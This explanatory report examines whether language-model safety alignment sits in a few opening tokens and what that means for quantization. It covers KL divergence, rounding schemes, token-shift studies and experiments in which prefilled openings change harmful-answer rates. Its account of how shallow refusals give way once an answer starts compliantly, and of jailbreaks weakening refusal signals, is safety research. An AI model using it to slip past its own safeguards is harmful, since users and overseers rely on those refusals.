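# Whether safety alignment is confined to a few token choices, and what that means for compressing language models

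## Background: token choices, alignment tuning and compression

Safety alignment trains a language model to decline harmful requests. Compression shrinks a finished model so that it needs less memory and runs faster. This raises the question of whether an aligned model still refuses harmful requests after compression. Comparisons of models before and after alignment training show that the two versions mostly pick the same next word. Some researchers infer that a compression method could keep a model safe by protecting the comparatively few choices that differ.

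### How a model picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which can be a single token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing". Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in Meta's Llama 3. At each step the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into one score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry.

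The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For a toy vocabulary of "Sorry", "Sure" and "The" with logits 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

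The model then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy probabilities become 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*).

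The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes the next distribution from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of the first token given the request, times the probability of the second given the request and the first, and so on. An early token is a condition in every later factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and that 1% of the "Sorry" answers and 80% of the "Sure" answers are harmful. Overall, 8.9% of answers are harmful. If the opening probabilities shift to 60% and 40% and nothing else changes, that figure rises to 32.6%. Under greedy decoding the same shift has no effect, because "Sorry" is still the more probable opening. If "Sure" became more probable, the whole answer would change at once.

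### Base models and aligned models

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The result is a base model, which continues text and so may not answer a question. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that it may instead repeat the question or make up more questions.

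Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model to imitate good answers to sample requests. Preference training uses comparisons in which a person marks one answer to a request as better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model and instead raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for everything after pre-training.

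In this report, an aligned model is a base model that has gone through instruction tuning and preference or safety training. Llama 2 Chat, for example, is the aligned version of Llama 2. When a base model and its aligned version share a vocabulary, researchers can give both the same text and directly compare their next-token distributions.

The usual yardstick for that comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q,

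KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) ),

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Let p be the 90–10 split between "Sorry" and "Sure" and q the 60–40 split. Then KL(p‖q) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which is about 0.23. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.31, so the order matters. Identical distributions give zero.

KL divergence does not show whether the most likely token has changed. If the probabilities of two tokens shift from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23, but the same token remains more likely. A shift from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51% changes which token is more likely, with a divergence of only 0.0008. A compression method that keeps the average divergence low can therefore still change the most likely token when the top two have nearly equal probabilities.

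KL divergence is also used in training. The RLHF objective that Krishnamurthy describes rewards good answers and subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model, typically the base model or its instruction-tuned version. Because of this penalty, we would expect the aligned model to agree with the reference model most of the time.

### Compression by rounding

People compress models mainly because the models are too big for the hardware. *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 35 GB at 4 bits. The smaller version can often fit on a single accelerator chip when the larger one cannot. Compressed models also run faster, because the chip has less weight data to fetch from memory at every step. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka,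 Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) cites 136 tokens per second for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 at 16 bits and 212 at 4 bits on the same Nvidia chip.

Pruning compresses a model by removing some of its weights, in effect setting them to zero. Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds each to a coarse grid. In the standard form,

q = clamp( round(w / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1 ) and ŵ = s × (q − z).

Here w is the original weight and b is the number of bits. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and the zero point z is the integer that represents a weight of zero. The clamp moves any value outside the grid to the nearest end. Memory holds the integer q, and the model computes with ŵ.

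If a group of weights runs from −0.6 to 0.9, four bits give 16 levels with 15 steps between them, so the scale s is 1.5/15 = 0.1 and the zero point z is 6. A weight of 0.234 is stored as round(0.234/0.1) + 6 = 8 and read back as 0.1 × (8 − 6) = 0.2, an error of 0.034. For a weight inside the grid's range, the error never exceeds half the scale, here 0.05. Two bits give four levels, so s grows to 0.5, z becomes 1, and the same weight is read back as 0. A group of 128 neighbouring weights commonly shares one scale and one zero point.

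Papers define the zero point differently. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) uses an integer, as above, so that a real value of zero is represented exactly. *NeUQI* (2025) allows fractional values. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula s × round((w − z)/s) + z, where z is an offset in the same units as the weights.

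Post-training quantization rounds a finished model without retraining its weights. Rakka and colleagues describe it as the most widely used way to compress language models, because retraining billions of weights is often impractical. Weight-only INT4 stores the weights as 4-bit integers and leaves the activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it processes text, at their original precision. W4A4 stores both weights and activations in 4 bits, which saves more but does more damage.

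Most of these methods tune their settings on a calibration set, a small sample of text that they run through the model. Wee and colleagues use 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so no refusal need ever enter the calculation. The usual objective is to minimise reconstruction error. For a layer with weights W and inputs X, that is

‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the layer's original output and its output after rounding. In the weight-only case X stays as it is.

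Reconstruction error is only a convenient stand-in for what users want. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) describes a direct test on models already quantized with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ. The researchers changed individual rounded weights to reduce the error on the calibration data, producing 560 altered weight matrices per method. Of these, 413 for AWQ and 264 for GPTQ made the model worse at predicting text outside the calibration set. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a third method, AQLM. After a change of calibration text, its reconstruction error rose in all six comparisons, while task accuracy improved in five.

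Accuracy scores don't closely track token choices either. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format. Average accuracy over six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points, but the top-ranked token changed at 8 to 13% of positions, depending on the text. Most of those changes must be harmless to benchmark performance, but changing the first word of a refusal might not be harmless.

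### Three meanings of "a small set"

The claim that alignment changes only a small part of a model can mean at least three things, and the literature slides between them.

The claim that alignment is confined to a small set can refer to positions, vocabulary entries or weights. Positions are places in the answer, counted from its first token, and Lin and colleagues classify 5 to 7% of them as shifted. For vocabulary entries, the claim is that at a given point in the text, training moved the probabilities of a few tokens and left the rest roughly where they were. Wee and colleagues have this in mind when they aim part of their method at 500 of the 128,000 entries. They select the 500 again for each input, so the set is small at any one moment but could be large over a whole conversation. For weights, the claim is that the change is in a small fraction of the numbers that make up the network.

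None of these implies another. For example, retraining a model that always writes 100 tokens might change its distribution only at the first position. Every entry in the vocabulary may still have a new probability there, and every weight in the network may have changed slightly.

In the original model, adding 2 to the logit of "however" at every step requires changing only one stored number if the architecture has an adjustable constant for each vocabulary entry, like the one in Krishnamurthy's equations. This changes one entry's logit at all 100 positions. Softmax scales down the other entries' probabilities by a common factor, so their order stays the same. Training could also produce much the same effect through tiny adjustments in every layer, so we can't tell how many weights changed just from seeing that one entry's logit moved.

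Changing one weight that multiplies a single component of the hidden state just before the final layer also affects every position. Practically every logit depends on that component, so the change shifts logits across the vocabulary.

Comparisons of base and aligned models usually count the token positions where the two differ, whereas a quantizer compresses a model by rounding its weights. An engineer who knows that few positions changed still doesn't know which weights to keep at high precision. The engineer could use the relevant output tokens as a target and adjust the compression until they are correct, but experiments would have to show whether this preserves refusals.

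### Measuring safety

The most direct measures of safety are based on responses that the model writes freely. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that it answers harmfully. Another language model often judges the responses, and the results depend on its instructions. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses one prompt to judge whether a response enables harm and another to judge whether it contains a refusal, so a response that refuses and then gives the instructions anyway counts as both harmful and a refusal.

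The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a gibberish answer is neither a refusal nor a harmful success. A model badly damaged by compression can therefore have a very low attack success rate and appear safe.

SafetyBench (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, from mental health to illegal activities. One question is about which of several ways to stop food drying out in a microwave are safe. Random guessing scores 36.7%. On the English version, without worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat scored 58.8% and GPT-4 scored 88.9%. A model can score well without refusing anything, because it only has to recognise the safe option and receives no harmful requests.

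Zhang and colleagues tested whether models that recognize safe answers also write safe replies. They turned 70 hard questions into open-ended requests and graded six models' replies by hand. Accuracy on the original questions correlated strongly with the share of safe replies (0.91), which they took as support for the benchmark. But the two scores were far apart. Baichuan-chat-13B, a Chinese model, got 22.9% of the questions right and wrote safe replies 75.7% of the time. The sample of six models is also small, and a correlation across different models is little evidence about whether compressing one model would move both scores together.

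In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) found gaps as large between matched open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Baichuan2-13B gave safe answers to 100% of the open-ended questions but passed only 45% of the multiple-choice ones. Some of this 55-point gap comes from the format, since the same model also did worse on science questions when they were multiple-choice, though by only 18 points. Some may come from the marking, because a model passed a safety item only if it chose correctly however the options were ordered.

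Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, identified one direction in the hidden state that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks refusal. Pushing the hidden state along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse harmless requests while it still represented them as harmless. Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left the representation of harm intact. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the same separation in reasoning models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the cosine between the two directions was 0.16, where zero would mean they were perpendicular. Compression could in principle damage one direction and spare the other, so a steady SafetyBench score is weak evidence that a compressed model still refuses harmful requests.

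## Comparing a base model and an aligned model token by token

The idea that alignment training barely changes a language model predates the token counts that people now cite for it. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues reported in *LIMA* that supervised fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a good assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, and alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Lin and colleagues considered this support indirect because a thousand examples could in principle change a model a great deal. They therefore compared the next-token distributions of base and aligned models directly.

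### Replaying an answer through the base model

The aligned model first answers a request by greedy decoding, so every token in the answer is its top choice. At each position in the answer, Lin and colleagues then give the base model the request and the aligned model's preceding tokens, even where the base model would have preferred different ones. They rank the whole vocabulary by the base model's probabilities for the next token. The base rank is the place of the aligned model's token in that ranking. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, which means the two models agree. It is marginal if the rank is 2 or 3, because the base model could still plausibly have sampled the same token. It is shifted if the rank is greater than 3.

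For the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The paper also gives a range of 5 to 7% shifted for three pairs of models, including this one, though 7.8% is slightly above that range. The other two pairs were Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, and much the same words shifted in all three pairs.

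Under greedy decoding, the base model would choose a different token from the aligned model at 22.3% of positions. If these disagreements fell at random, the base model would reproduce a 20-token passage of the aligned model's output exactly in fewer than 1% of cases. The differences at marginal positions seem harmless only if the base model samples its tokens, and even then a token's rank doesn't show its probability. A second-ranked token might have a probability of 45% or 0.5%.

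The shifted tokens were mostly ones that Lin and colleagues call stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Here", "However", and the beginning of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's choices matched the aligned model's for "Chihuahua" and for the animal's weight and length. Lin and colleagues concluded that the model's knowledge came from pre-training and its style from alignment, as Zhou and colleagues had supposed.

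But "cannot", "sorry", "Instead" and the first part of "apologize" also shifted often, and the paper puts these safety words in the stylistic group. That grouping seems doubtful, since replacing "can" with "cannot" reverses the answer the user gets. The averages also cover 1,000 varied instructions from nine datasets, not just harmful requests, so the share of shifted tokens in refusals could be quite different.

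### Scoring vocabulary entries on harmful requests

Base rank classifies positions. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the vocabulary entries that the aligned model relies on when it refuses. They needed this list for PACT, a fine-tuning method that holds a model to its original probabilities for those entries so that further training does not weaken its refusals.

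They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions from a dataset called WildJailbreak, then replayed the answers through its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. For a request x, an answer y and a vocabulary entry v, the difference at position t is

Δₜ(v) = p_aligned(v | x, y before t) − p_base(v | x, y before t).

The score d(v) is the average of this difference over all positions and all requests. Wang and colleagues kept the 50 entries with the highest scores and called them safety tokens. The top ten, in order, are "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

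Only "cannot" suggests a refusal on its own. Several of the others look like pieces of a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide that", which would explain why their probabilities rose. The averaging also favours common words. Suppose every answer has 100 tokens. If training raises the probability of "I" by 80 percentage points at the first position and nowhere else, its score is 0.008. A comma that gains 4 points at each of 20 positions gets the same score, even though the first change could decide the whole answer and the second might only be a change in punctuation style.

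The score ranks the entire vocabulary and has no natural cut-off, so choosing to keep 50 entries does not show that training changed only 50. When Wang and colleagues varied this number in their fine-tuning method, PACT, they got the best results at 50 and fairly stable safety up to 1,600. That stability makes the number easier to choose, but it doesn't show how many entries matter. It may come partly from PACT weighting each entry by its score, which gives low-ranked entries little influence on the target.

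Another approach chooses a new set at every position, taking the entries whose probabilities changed most in either direction. Wee and colleagues use a difference of this kind to choose the 500-entry sets in their quantization method. Such a set can include "Sure" because its probability fell, whereas the PACT score counts only rises.

### The three measures on one short answer

Suppose an aligned model answers a harmful request with "Sorry, I", and consider only those three tokens. The probabilities below are invented, and all other vocabulary entries have zero probability.

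| Answer so far | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | "Sorry" 90%, "I" 5%, "The" 3%, "Sure" 2% | "I" 50%, "Sure" 25%, "The" 20%, "Sorry" 5% |
| Sorry | comma 52%, "but" 48% | "but" 52%, comma 48% |
| Sorry, | "I" 95%, "but" 5% | "I" 50%, "but" 30%, "The" 20% |

The three chosen tokens have base ranks of 4, 2 and 1, so the first position is shifted, the second is marginal and the third is unshifted.

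An entry's PACT score is its average change over the three positions. "Sorry" gains 85 points at one position, so its score is +28.3. The comma scores +1.3. "I" loses 45 points at the first position and gains 45 at the third, so its score is zero. "Sure", "but" and "The" have negative scores. If we keep two safety tokens, they are "Sorry" and the comma.

The two largest absolute changes are for "Sorry" and "I" at the first position, the comma and "but" at the second, and "I" and "but" at the third.

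The measures therefore give different results for "I", which is in the absolute-difference set twice but not on the PACT list. The comma is on the PACT list with a gain of 4 points at one position. Base rank shows no change at the third position, although training nearly doubled the probability of "I" there. It does show a change at the second position, where two almost equally probable tokens swapped places. The KL divergence of the aligned distribution from the base distribution is about 0.52 at the third position and 0.003 at the second, the reverse of the order given by base rank. The absolute-difference method also has a weakness at the second position, where it must select two entries even though hardly anything changed.

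In the real data, "I" comes first on the PACT list, so its gains evidently outweighed its losses. For other entries, gains and losses may have cancelled out, but we can't tell which from the published top ten.

The problem comes from averaging the log-probability difference over positions, and its sign is worth keeping. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several measures for finding the tokens that matter in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, counting how many tokens had to be replaced to match the trained model's accuracy. All the measures eventually reached that accuracy, but the signed difference in log-probability needed fewer replacements than entropy or divergence, which carry no direction.

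Taking logarithms also changes which tokens stand out. A rise from 0.1% to 5% adds 4.9 percentage points and multiplies the probability by 50, while a rise from 50% to 90% adds 40 points and multiplies it by 1.8. The PACT score is larger for the second change, and a log-probability score is larger for the first. Neither score shows whether a different token has become the most likely one.

### What the shared prefix hides

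At the third position of the example, the base model is given the prefix "Sorry," from the aligned model and, like that model, predicts "I" next. But it gave "Sorry" a probability of 5%, so it would start 95% of its own answers differently. Agreement late in a refusal therefore mostly shows that the base model can finish a refusal that it would seldom have started.

In a related observation about helpful answers, Lin and colleagues report that the base model answers the question fluently when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". They take this as evidence that the base model already had the knowledge, which seems right. It is equally good evidence that supplying a few tokens can hide a large difference in what the two models would do by themselves.

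The share of shifted positions is best read as how often the base model would need correcting to stay on the aligned model's path. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its own comparison in much the same terms and tests how much a few corrections can matter. The test used Qwen2.5-32B and SimpleRL, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model scored about 8% and SimpleRL about 25%.

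In one experiment, SimpleRL generated the answers, but the base model supplied the next token wherever the two models' next-token distributions differed by more than a set threshold. Replacing about 29 tokens per answer, or 5% of the text, lowered the score to the base model's level. In the reverse experiment, the base model generated most of each answer, and inserting about 38 tokens per answer from SimpleRL, or 3.9%, raised the base model's score above 25%.

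The reverse experiment partly avoids the prefix problem, because the base model was continuing text that was largely its own and still needed few corrections. Both experiments also show that a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee similar performance, since two models can agree on about 95% of tokens and differ threefold in how many problems they solve. Most of the base model's substitutes even looked reasonable to a human reader. However, these were mathematics problems, and a mistake in a proof may not have the same effect as a mistake at the start of a refusal.

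### Safety training and everything else

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differs from Qwen2.5-7B by all of its post-training, which taught it to hold a conversation and follow instructions as well as to refuse. The PACT score can't separate the effects of these changes. "I" and "assistant" could be on the list because the model now speaks as an assistant, whatever the request, and commas could be there because chat answers use more of them.

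Wang and colleagues compute the score on harmful questions only. A useful control would be to compute it on harmless requests too and subtract the second score from the first. Entries that training made more likely everywhere would drop down the list, while those it made more likely only in refusals would stay near the top. The subtraction would remove general changes of style, but it would not isolate refusals perfectly, because an aligned model may open both a refusal and friendly advice with the same "I".

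Some evidence suggests that safety is more superficial than the rest of alignment. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a base model only the part of alignment that restyles its tokens. The restyled model matched the aligned model on safety and on avoiding toxic language, but fell short on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers also could not reduce the KL divergence from the aligned model to zero. If this is right, the superficial alignment hypothesis is overstated for alignment as a whole but closer to the truth for refusals. The claim about refusals would still cover only behaviour on particular safety tests, and it does not show how many weights hold the change.

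### Separating a token from its position

A token can also score highly because of its position. Aligned and base models differ most near the start of an answer, so any word that often comes first, such as "I", would score somewhat higher even if it had nothing to do with safety.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by comparing a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a copy given an extra instruction to refuse. Both copies have the same weights, so general chat training cannot explain any difference between them. The copy without the instruction answered 500 harmful prompts, half of them plain and half adversarial. The researchers then ran those answers through both copies and、at every position, calculated the symmetric KL divergence, the mean of the KL divergences in the two directions.

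For each token that occurred at least 15 times, they averaged the divergence over all the places where it occurred. Then they worked out what its positions alone would predict. They took the average divergence at each of those positions across all the answers, and averaged these figures to get a position baseline. What remains belongs to the token:

residual = (mean divergence where the token occurs) − (position baseline).

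Suppose "Sure" occurs equally often at positions 1 and 5. Across all answers, the divergence averages 2.0 at position 1 and 1.0 at position 5, so the baseline for "Sure" is 1.5. If the divergence averages 4.0 where "Sure" occurs, the residual is 2.5, and position explains less than half of the divergence there.

In the real data, the ten tokens with the highest divergence included "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", along with markers of structured text such as "Title" and the double asterisk for bold type. Their residuals were larger than their baselines, so position only partly explains their high divergence.

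The split is imprecise. Fu and colleagues picked the ten tokens for their high divergence, which favours tokens with large residuals. But if most answers begin with "Sure", the average at position 1 largely reflects "Sure" itself, and subtracting it causes the opposite error by removing some of the effect the researchers wanted to isolate. The comparison also measures the effect of an instruction to refuse, which may differ from the effect of safety training.

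None of the tokens just named, which open compliant answers, is in the PACT top ten, which consists of words from refusals. The lists probably differ because the researchers replayed answers from different kinds of models. Wang and colleagues used an aligned model, which mostly refuses, while Fu and colleagues used one that gave harmful answers to 83% of requests on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The scores also measure different things. PACT identifies entries that gained probability, while Fu and colleagues assign the divergence at each position to the token the model wrote there. The two lists could well describe two sides of the same choice between refusing and complying, in which case a method that protected only one list would leave out half of that choice.

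Even a good list of safety tokens has limits, because the same word can be critical in one place and irrelevant in another. Meng and colleagues found "the" among the most frequent tokens at positions where their two models diverged strongly, but it was there because it is a common word. The models hardly differed at the great majority of places where "the" occurred. A method that uses a fixed list treats every occurrence of a word alike unless it also considers context.

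### Newer models and reinforcement learning

In newer models trained with reinforcement learning, the fraction of tokens on which the base and aligned models differ is still small, and often smaller than in 2023. After supervised fine-tuning, it is about the same as in 2023 or larger. All these comparisons need next-token probabilities from both versions, so they use open-weight models.

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason and applied Lin and colleagues' categories to them. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same problem against one another. The first row below repeats the Llama 2 figures for comparison.

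| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 2 Chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning data | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The supervised row is very close to the Llama 2 row, but this may be partly coincidence. Zhang and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions, so their figures don't include the change from predicting raw text to holding a conversation. They also give one set of figures for each training method, without a breakdown by model.

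Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found the same contrast when they started from a true base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one version to imitate a larger model's solutions to a set of mathematics problems, and another on the same problems by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The average change in rank was 10.6 for the supervised model and 0.98 for the reinforcement-learned one. Single tokens can strongly affect this average, since one token at rank 10,000 in a 1,000-token answer adds 10 to it. But the supervised model also had the higher KL divergence, at 0.372 versus 0.084 on mathematics problems and 0.283 versus 0.019 on an instruction-following test.

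One example asks for a resignation email. The answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning had 14 tokens whose rank had changed, including the angle brackets the prompt required. The supervised model's answer had 158, including several instances of "Wait" and one "Hmm" that were no use in an email. These counts are not adjusted for length, and a model that writes out its reasoning produces more tokens overall.

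Meng and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. SimpleRL had almost no divergence from its base model at more than 98% of positions. DAPO, a less restrained form of reinforcement learning, had almost none at more than 83%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions.

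They also found that even at positions with high divergence, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Lin and colleagues would have called most of those positions unshifted or marginal. Part of the gap between the 17% of positions that changed under DAPO and the 0.2% that shifted under GRPO therefore comes from the different measures used.

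A penalty for moving away from the starting model can't be the only reason that reinforcement learning changes so little, because DAPO has no such penalty. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* argues from the mathematics of training that the updates concentrate on tokens to which the model gave low probability. Training therefore has little effect on the tokens that the model was already sure of, which make up much of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, makes the model imitate somebody else's wording throughout, even where it differs from the model's own for no important reason.

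These newer studies rewarded correct answers, mostly in mathematics, and none trained a model to refuse. A reward for safe answers might spread its changes across tokens differently. Still, the comparison suggests that the fraction of positions where the models differ depends on the training method. A model that learned to refuse by imitating written refusals could differ from its base model at many more positions than one that learned by reinforcement, even if the two refused equally often.

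Models that reason at length fit the 2023 findings less well. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took answers from a 32-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and replayed them through models with 1.5 billion weights. They counted every position where the two models' top tokens differed, the same measure that gave 22.3% for Llama 2. When the small model was a base model or an ordinary chat model, disagreement fell to about 20% early in the answer and then rose back to around 30%. Between a chat model and its base model, disagreement fell and stayed low.

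The models differ in size by a factor of about 20, which confounds the comparison. But size can't explain all the differences, because a small reasoning model from the same family closely matched the large one throughout. The tokens that differed were mostly signs of thinking aloud, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

*Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which also uses base rank with a threshold of 3, warns that absolute positions can mislead when reasoning answers vary in length. Token 500 may be in the middle of one answer and at the end of another. Counting from the start of each sentence avoids some of this difficulty. Li and colleagues counted this way to find out why a longer context had not brought the models closer together. Disagreement dropped from about 40% at a sentence's first token to about 15% within a few tokens, then jumped again when the next sentence began. In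 a model like this, the choices that distinguish it from the base model recur throughout the answer, so protecting only the opening would miss most of them.

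## Why the change is concentrated at the start of an answer

A model trained to refuse seems to depart from its base model mostly in the first few tokens of an answer, whereas a reasoning model departs from its base model repeatedly throughout. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called the first pattern shallow safety alignment. In a shallowly aligned model, training has changed the next-token distributions mainly at the first few positions of an answer, which is enough to produce a basic refusal. A plan to keep a compressed model safe by protecting the opening tokens of its answers depends on this pattern, so it matters whether the pattern is inherent in language models or comes from how developers trained the models measured so far.

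### Divergence inside a harmful answer

Lin and colleagues replayed the aligned model's own answers, so on a harmful request their base model would usually have been reading a refusal. Qi and colleagues wanted to know what happens partway through a harmful answer, which an aligned model hardly ever writes. They took the 330 harmful instructions in a benchmark called HEx-PHI and obtained a harmful answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then gave the instruction x and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer y to an aligned model and to its base model, and calculated

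KL( p_aligned(· | x, y before k) ‖ p_base(· | x, y before k) )

for each position k. With both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions than later on.

Low divergence between the aligned and base models late in a refusal shows only that the base model can finish a refusal once it has started. Divergence is also low late in a harmful answer, which shows that the aligned model continues harmful text much as the base model would. An aligned model's safety therefore weakens considerably if its answer starts with something other than a refusal.

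As with the PACT score, some of the early peak may come from general chat training. This hardly affects the finding about later positions, because low divergence there means no part of post-training changed the distributions much.

A model like this can still do very well on a safety test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model opens 25% of its answers to harmful requests with "Sure", that 80% of those answers are harmful, and that no other opening leads to harm. Overall, 20% of its answers are harmful. If training cuts the probability of "Sure" to 0.1% but leaves the model's behaviour after "Sure" unchanged, that share drops to 0.08%, and the model would probably give no harmful answers in a test of 330 requests.

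### What a refusal opening does to a base model

The aligned models that Qi and colleagues tested usually began their refusals with one of a few phrases. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's aligned version began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

The researchers tested how much these openings matter by starting the base model's answer with one of them and letting the model continue. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the result was harmful. The table shows three of the five openings they tried.

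| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the aligned versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. A base model with no safety training came close to these rates when its answers began with a few supplied words of refusal. Qi and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to fulfil the request, and a model can learn that from pre-training.

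Llama 2 gave seven times as many harmful answers after "I apologize" as after "I apologize, but I cannot", perhaps because "I apologize" can lead into "for the delay" and then a full answer. The test measures only harm, so a base model that wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" and then changed the subject would count as safe. The results therefore don't show that base models write good refusals.

Safety training has an easy way to succeed, because raising the probability of a few opening tokens is enough to achieve most of the safety that a benchmark measures. The divergence results suggest that Llama 2 and Gemma learned to refuse largely in this way.

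### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples that models learn from. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning refuse harmful requests from the first word. Nobody naturally writes two sentences of harmful instructions and then refuses, so the training data has no examples of what to do after a bad start.

Reinforcement learning does little to fill this gap. The model could learn from its own bad answers, but it soon stops producing them. In the invented example above, where "Sure" has a probability of 0.1%, only about 10 in 10,000 sampled answers would reach the positions after "Sure", and the rest would carry no information about those positions. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, the reward creates almost no pressure to change anything later in the answer.

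*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes the same limit in the opposite direction. The researchers ran reinforcement learning in an environment where models could learn harmful behaviour. Two base models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B, learned a good deal of it, while some chat models of the same size learned little or none. The researchers suggest that the chat models' safety training made harmful behaviour too rare for the reward to reinforce. If so, reinforcement learning does not change behaviour that a model never tries during training, whether good or bad.

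This explanation is incomplete because DPO trains on stored pairs of answers instead of sampling from the model, and the rejected answer may be harmful throughout. Another explanation, which also applies to DPO, is that the training signal weakens as an answer goes on.

Supervised training pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 5%, 1 − p is 0.95. After "Sorry, I cannot help with", the next token might already have a probability of 98%, so 1 − p is only 0.02.

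Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this idea into a theorem. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a model's tendency to carry on in the direction that the text has already taken. A base model has it on a set of requests and answers if, for any small number ε, there is some position t_c after which

p_base(next token | x, answer so far) > 1 − ε.

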